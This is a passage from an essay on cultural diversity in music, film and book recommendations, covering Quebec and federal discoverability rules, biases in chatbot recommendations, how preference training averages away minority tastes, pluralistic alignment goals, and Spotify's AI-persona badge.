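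Like Germany's planned duty, an investment rule affects which works get made but not who sees them. Quebec's act can bring existing French songs and films to people's attention, but it doesn't fund any. The two approaches would work better together than alone, if the governments could agree on who is in charge.

The CRTC can also regulate discoverability, and has been consulting on it. The Broadcasting Act bars it from requiring a specific algorithm, which seems a sensible limit. A regulator can require a result, such as a minimum share of recommendations, and let engineers choose between guaranteed places, reweighting and other methods.

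A service that faced both sets of rules would have to count the same songs in two ways, because federal policy is built mainly around Canadian works and Quebec's around works in French:

| Song | Counts as French-language | Counts as Canadian |
|---|---|---|
| In French, by a Montreal singer | Yes | Yes |
| In French, by a Paris rapper | Yes | No |
| In English, by a Toronto band | No | Yes |
| In Innu, by a singer from northern Quebec | No | Yes |

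A service trying to meet both targets with as few changes as possible would favour songs of the first kind. That would help Quebec's French-language musicians, provided the service didn't fill the places with the few who are already famous.

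## Whose values should set the target

The laws in Quebec and Ottawa deal with services that stock songs and films. Someone looking for a film can also ask a chatbot, which usually has no catalogue and no record of what other people watched. It names titles it learned about from its training text, sometimes with help from a web search. This gives an advantage to works that people have written about a lot in the web's most common languages. *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) puts English at about 46% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many models learn from, and Russian second at 6%.

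Developers then train the chatbot further on people's judgments of its answers, so they have to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them.

### What chatbots suggest

In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to pick 20 films for a user from a list of 500 highly rated ones. The prompt included at most one fact about the user. They counted films from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand as Western.

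| What the model knew about the user | Western films |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% |
| American | 94% |
| Muslim | 85% |
| Chinese | 48% |
| Japanese | 22% |
| African | 96% |

The paper doesn't give the Western share of the 500 films. If it was about 90%, the first row shows no bias. Comparing the rows is more informative. The Japanese user got about 16 non-Western films out of 20, so the 500 included at least that many, yet the model left out nearly all of them when it knew nothing about the user. The 500 may have included hardly any African films, which could explain the absurd-looking figure for the African user.

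Asking in another language doesn't reliably shift a model's answers toward that language's culture. *Musical ethnocentrism* asked two models for lists such as the top 100 singers. The United States dominated the lists, and asking in Chinese did not significantly increase mentions of China. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the language of a question did change the cultural background of the answer, but it tested requests for advice, not music.

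Chatbots also lean towards popular works, though perhaps no more than other recommenders do. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested GPT-4 on data from Last.fm. The works it recommended had an average of 102 recorded user interactions, compared with 153 for the most accurate conventional recommender, 348 for a list of the most popular items and 32 for a random list. On films, GPT-4 and the best conventional recommender leaned towards popular works about equally. GPT-4 is an old model, and earlier research found that it had memorised about 81% of a closely related film dataset, so the film result may be weak evidence about current chatbots.

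Popularity and prestige can also favour different works. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) repeatedly asked eight models which of two films they preferred. When the choice was between a film that critics admire but few people paid to see and a box-office hit that critics ignore, the models chose the critics' film between 66% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models leaned further towards the critics. The acclaimed films had about a twelfth as many user votes on the film site IMDb as the hits, so the amount of online attention can't explain the result. Most of the acclaimed films were not in English, while most of the hits were. A model can therefore favour Western films in one test and the Bengali classic *Pather Panchali* in another.

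The result depended heavily on the wording of the question. Three ways of asking about preference produced similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.85. When Jee and Shaw instead asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the ranking correlated with the others at only about 0.3. A company can therefore change a chatbot's target with one phrase in its hidden instructions. Neither wording is neutral. For example, a chatbot that follows critics passes on the taste of a particular social group, because art-house audiences are disproportionately university-educated professionals.

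The way a chatbot searches also affects which works get exposure. In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), a test of AI agents that find books, searches by fields such as country concentrated exposure on the most popular titles far more than keyword searches did.

Some people may soon let AI agents choose cultural works for them. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) had 348 people choose 10 to 15 items each from 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and compared their choices with those of AI agents. An agent that knew nothing about the person chose much more popular items than the person had, although its selections were slightly more varied. An agent given a short profile of the person, drawn from their past ChatGPT conversations, chose less popular items than the person had. Its selections covered categories about as evenly as the person's own, but the items were more alike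 by a second measure.

In the experiment, ChatGPT also sorted the items for some participants before they chose for themselves. This made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were, so handing over the decision mattered more than seeing a ranked list. But the participants could look through all 150 items, which nobody does with a full streaming catalogue.

### How an average can erase a taste

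In the usual training method, people compare two answers, and a program learns to give a higher score to whichever answer tends to win. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Under the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores.

Suppose people ask for one style of music to play at dinner. If 60% prefer jazz and 40% prefer fado, jazz scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score will recommend jazz to everyone, even if only 51% prefer it.

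Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If that model suggested jazz and fado equally often, the trained model's odds of suggesting jazz are 1.5^(1/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty:

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Answers that suggest jazz |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0 | 100% |

Always suggesting jazz and never fado isn't a malfunction, because it gives the chatbot the highest average score when it must name one style and knows nothing about the person. Jazz pleases 60% of people, while suggesting jazz 60% of the time and fado 40% of the time pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

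A chatbot can often avoid the choice by suggesting some of each or by asking which the person would like. But Bao, Huang and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that tests that score a single reply can penalise a chatbot for asking, because a confident answer looks more helpful. They add that developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise and discard those examples. For a question of taste, this removes the evidence that tastes differ. The paper is mainly an argument, supported by a pilot test on 91 invented prompts, so it doesn't show how much variety commercial chatbots have lost this way.

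### Asking 15,000 people

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well chatbots cover the range of answers people want. Most of the team worked at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in their own language and picked the best of four answers. Three of the answers differed in their values. One was balanced and two leaned in opposite directions, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone grieving. The fourth was the standard reply of a Meta model.

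The analysis used two scales from a long-running international survey of values, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones and the other from an emphasis on security to self-expression. People in every country varied widely around a balanced average. The 21 chatbots that Zhang and colleagues tested in English leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive answers, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Some shifted towards traditional answers in Hindi.

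The study probably overstates how much people differ. Each person's two scores come from about 14 choices in total, so some of the spread between people is chance. Each chatbot's scores average many more answers. But chance can't explain why the people centred on balanced answers and the chatbots didn't.

A narrow range of answers also limits what developers can learn. If a grieving person is offered four secular replies, developers can't tell from the person's choice that they wanted a prayer. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average across models. When they told the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Chatbots learned about people's differing values much better from answers collected this way from one model than from answers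 collected independently from 21 models.

The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The dataset covers values in everyday conversations, not taste in novels or songs, but comparisons of cultural works also need varied options. If people compare four lists of great novels and all four contain only European and American classics, their votes can't show whether anyone would have preferred a list with Yoruba or Bengali novels.

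### Ten great novels

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to make AI systems represent many sets of values instead of one averaged set. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, distinguishes three goals. Each would lead to a very different answer to a request for ten great novels.

Overton pluralism means showing the range of views that people support. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable. The chatbot might list *Middlemarch*, *Things Fall Apart*, *Dream of the Red Chamber* and a much-loved fantasy novel, and explain that readers disagree about what makes a novel great. Adding obscure titles at random wouldn't count, because readers have to support each choice.

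Under steerable pluralism, the chatbot follows a perspective that the user specifies. If a user asks for ten great novels according to Brazilian critics, the list must match what those critics admire rather than a foreigner's idea of Brazil. This doesn't help users who ask for ten great novels without specifying a perspective.

Distributional pluralism means giving answers as often as people in a chosen population give them:

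P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here, x is the question, y is an answer and g is the population. P_M is the model's probability of giving the answer, and P_H is the share of people who give it. Under this goal, if novels in small languages get 2% of readers' nominations, they should fill 2% of the places, or one place in every five lists of ten. Most people who asked once would see no such novels. Like calibration, this goal could preserve the effects of past recommendations.

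The Overton goal is therefore the closest of the three to the pluralism target, but researchers seem to have studied it least. Only four of the 29 papers that met the survey's strictest criteria pursued it, and none of those four did so for a particular country or subgroup.

The result also depends on which population is chosen, since matching the world's readers would give a very different list from matching Denmark's. A model can also match a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. Suppose a population has equal numbers of older and younger readers, and 80% of the older readers and 20% of the younger ones prefer realist novels. A model that swaps these percentages will still get the overall figure of 50% right.

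Personalisation has the opposite weakness. Wu and Bodhwani point out that predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement across a population. A reader who mostly buys thrillers and asks for great novels may get ten thrillers she would enjoy, though she may well think some of the greatest novels are ones she would never read to relax. She also wouldn't learn from the list that other readers admire different books.

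If every reader's list is equally accurate, the lists together may cover many traditions, as the four listeners' separate tastes did. But a tradition that is nobody's favourite will appear on none of them, even if thousands of people would have enjoyed one of its novels. Matz and colleagues' experiment with agents shows that personalisation can keep people different from one another while making the items in each person's selection more alike.

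### When Spotify decided what counts as an artist

Someone still has to choose among the three goals and specify the population. At present, the companies that run the systems mostly make these choices. For example, Spotify announced in August 2026 that it would put an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles with an AI-generated identity and, by default, exclude their music from all its recommendations. The rule took effect about five weeks later, though people can still search for the music and follow the artists.

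Artists can apply the badge themselves. The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* reports that Spotify also labels profiles that present a photorealistic AI-generated person, starting with those with the largest audiences, and uses both human reviewers and software. Artists can appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026) says that Spotify had excluded 50 million tracks from recommendations as AI "slop" by 20 October.

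The badge depends on the artist's identity rather than on how the music was made. A real singer can generate every note with AI and stay in the recommendations, but a guitarist who hides behind an AI-generated face can lose their place there even if they play every note themselves. Spotify told Fortune (2026) that artists use AI in many ways but that it can clearly determine whether a profile represents an actual human, so it seems to have chosen the rule that was easiest to enforce.

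Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objects that a label should inform listeners, not determine who gets an audience. If people dislike a song, they will skip it, and the recommender will learn from that. Geudens cites a survey for Deezer in which 97% of participants failed to tell fully AI-generated music from human music in a blind test. This is a strong objection if the target is based only on people's preferences about how songs sound. But people can also care who made a song, just as they care whether a signed football shirt is real. Spotify says listeners dislike discovering that an apparently human artist was AI-generated. That clearly justifies the badge, but excluding the music from recommendations needs further justification, because a listener who sees the badge could decide for herself.

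Spotify's rule excluding non-human artists from its recommendations may protect human musicians from competitors who can produce thousands of songs a day. It doesn't directly make recommendations more varied, since an American hit may replace an excluded song. But it shows that a platform can impose a cultural value on its recommendations worldwide, within weeks and without a vote. Spotify therefore can't plausibly claim that recommending more Welsh songs is beyond its technical ability or outside its role.

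### A listener in Marseille

This section compares the possible decision-makers using the example of a woman who grew up in Algeria speaking Mozabite and now lives in Marseille. She works in French and listens to French rap, Algerian raï and Mozabite songs. Mozabite is one of the smaller Berber languages, and far more Algerians speak Kabyle, another Berber language, so she belongs to a minority among Algeria's Berber speakers, who are themselves a minority. For decades after independence, Arabic was Algeria's only official language. In 2016 the constitution also made Tamazight, the general name for the country's Berber languages, official.

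If users decide, each listener can set her own mix and change it whenever she likes, and no government chooses for her. This suits people with several cultures better than any other option. But a listener who chooses Mozabite songs can't introduce them to anyone else through her own settings. Letting users vote on a shared default wouldn't solve this either, because a simple majority could give every recommendation to the most popular style.

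A platform can also handle her mixed tastes well, because it can learn them from what she plays, without data on her origins. It has much less commercial reason to help a language with few speakers, and it may not have a label for Mozabite. Companies also have a reason to give in to governments that control access to their customers. If a government demanded that a platform stop recommending Mozabite protest songs, listeners might never find out that it had agreed. Under Spotify's persona rule, a singer who used an AI-generated face for fear of reprisals would also risk losing recommendations abroad as well as at home.

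Unlike users, states can bind every large service through laws such as Quebec's, and in a democracy voters can remove the people who wrote them. But states tend to protect the cultures they officially recognise. Before 2016, an Algerian rule in favour of the national language would have promoted Arabic, and officials could have defended it as protection against French. In Marseille, a rule in favour of French works wouldn't help Mozabite songs either. Democratic governments are less likely to suppress minority cultures, but they can easily overlook them.

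Cultural communities know their own music best, and giving them a say in the target would help them resist an official culture. But it is hard to decide who speaks for them. A council for all Berber speakers in France might consist mostly of Kabyle speakers, who could meet a target for Berber music without choosing a single Mozabite song. And if each listener could join only one community, people who belong to several would have to choose between them.

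Current evidence is far too weak to justify skipping the consultation and replacing the council with AI predictions of what each community wants. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on discussions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Given a description of a community and an average of four possible replies, the best model identified the reply that the community liked most only 40% of the time. Models did worse on small communities, which have the most to lose from a wrong guess. However, Reddit communities are not cultures, and newer models may do better.

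Even an accurate prediction for a group can hide disagreement within it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, predicted survey answers around the world by generating several viewpoints for each demographic group. Their predictions were 8% to 26% closer to people's answers than those of an earlier method that gave each broad community a single set of predictions. The methods differed in other ways too, so this is only modest evidence that modelling disagreement within groups improves predictions. Giving each group equal weight was also slightly more accurate than weighting groups by size, but this doesn't show that small groups deserve an equal say.

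### Principles that people could accept

Each of these decision-makers would fail the woman in Marseille in some way, and people would disagree about which failure matters most. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, addressed this kind of disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their different beliefs, not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. In his view, imposing one group's beliefs on everyone would be a form of domination even if that group were right.

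Gabriel considered three ways to look for such principles. People could start with what different moral traditions already agree on, such as basic human rights. They could ask what they would choose if they did not know their own place in society, as in Rawls's thought experiment. Or they could combine their actual views through a fair method such as voting.

Existing agreement could probably support a few basic rules for recommenders. Devout and secular listeners, or Arabic and Mozabite speakers, might all accept that a service shouldn't hide songs because of their language, that it should disclose when it promotes something for cultural reasons, and that a person's explicit request should override the default. Each side would want these protections if the other were in charge. Agreement on such rules is the best defence against a government that favours an official culture, because the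 rules would bind the government too. But it gives little guidance on whether a default list should include one local song or three.

Rawls's thought experiment gives more guidance, but people using it can still disagree about what to choose. Suppose reserving one place in every list for little-heard traditions takes 1 unit of enjoyment from each of 97 listeners in every 100 and gives the other three 20 units each. The total falls by 97 − 60 = 37 units. Suppose also that someone must judge this rule without knowing which listener she will be. If she wants the highest average enjoyment, she will reject it. If she cares most about the worst-served listeners, she will accept it, provided those three started out far behind the rest. Rawls himself gave priority to the worst-off when judging how a society distributes rights, opportunities and income, but it is not obvious that the same priority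 should apply to one place in a playlist.

The result of a vote depends on the voting method. Suppose 60% of listeners want jazz and 40% want fado, and they vote on a default list of ten songs. If they vote separately on each place, jazz wins all ten. If the service divides the places in proportion to the vote, jazz gets six and fado four. A tradition with 3% support gets nothing in a list of ten under either method, but it would get three of the hundred places in ten such lists if the service divided them proportionally. Proportional voting protects minorities better than majority voting, especially across many lists.

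A service could also let people divide their votes. The woman in Marseille could give half of her vote to French rap, a quarter to raï and a quarter to Mozabite songs, without having to declare which culture she belongs to. The organisers could keep the basic rules outside the vote, so that no majority could hide a minority's songs.

Letting subscribers vote on a default list raises serious practical problems. Most would never vote, and record companies and activists would have strong reasons to organise those who did. A randomly selected panel of listeners, with time to hear from musicians and engineers, would be harder for these groups to control, but a panel of 100 would probably include no Mozabite speakers. The organisers would have to invite some, which means deciding in advance which minorities matter enough to include.

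The organisers would also have to decide whether to hold votes by country or by language. A separate vote in each country would split Mozabite speakers in Algeria from those in France, where there may be too few to win a place. Combining votes by language across borders would help them, but only if the organisers counted Mozabite as a separate language rather than a dialect of Tamazight.
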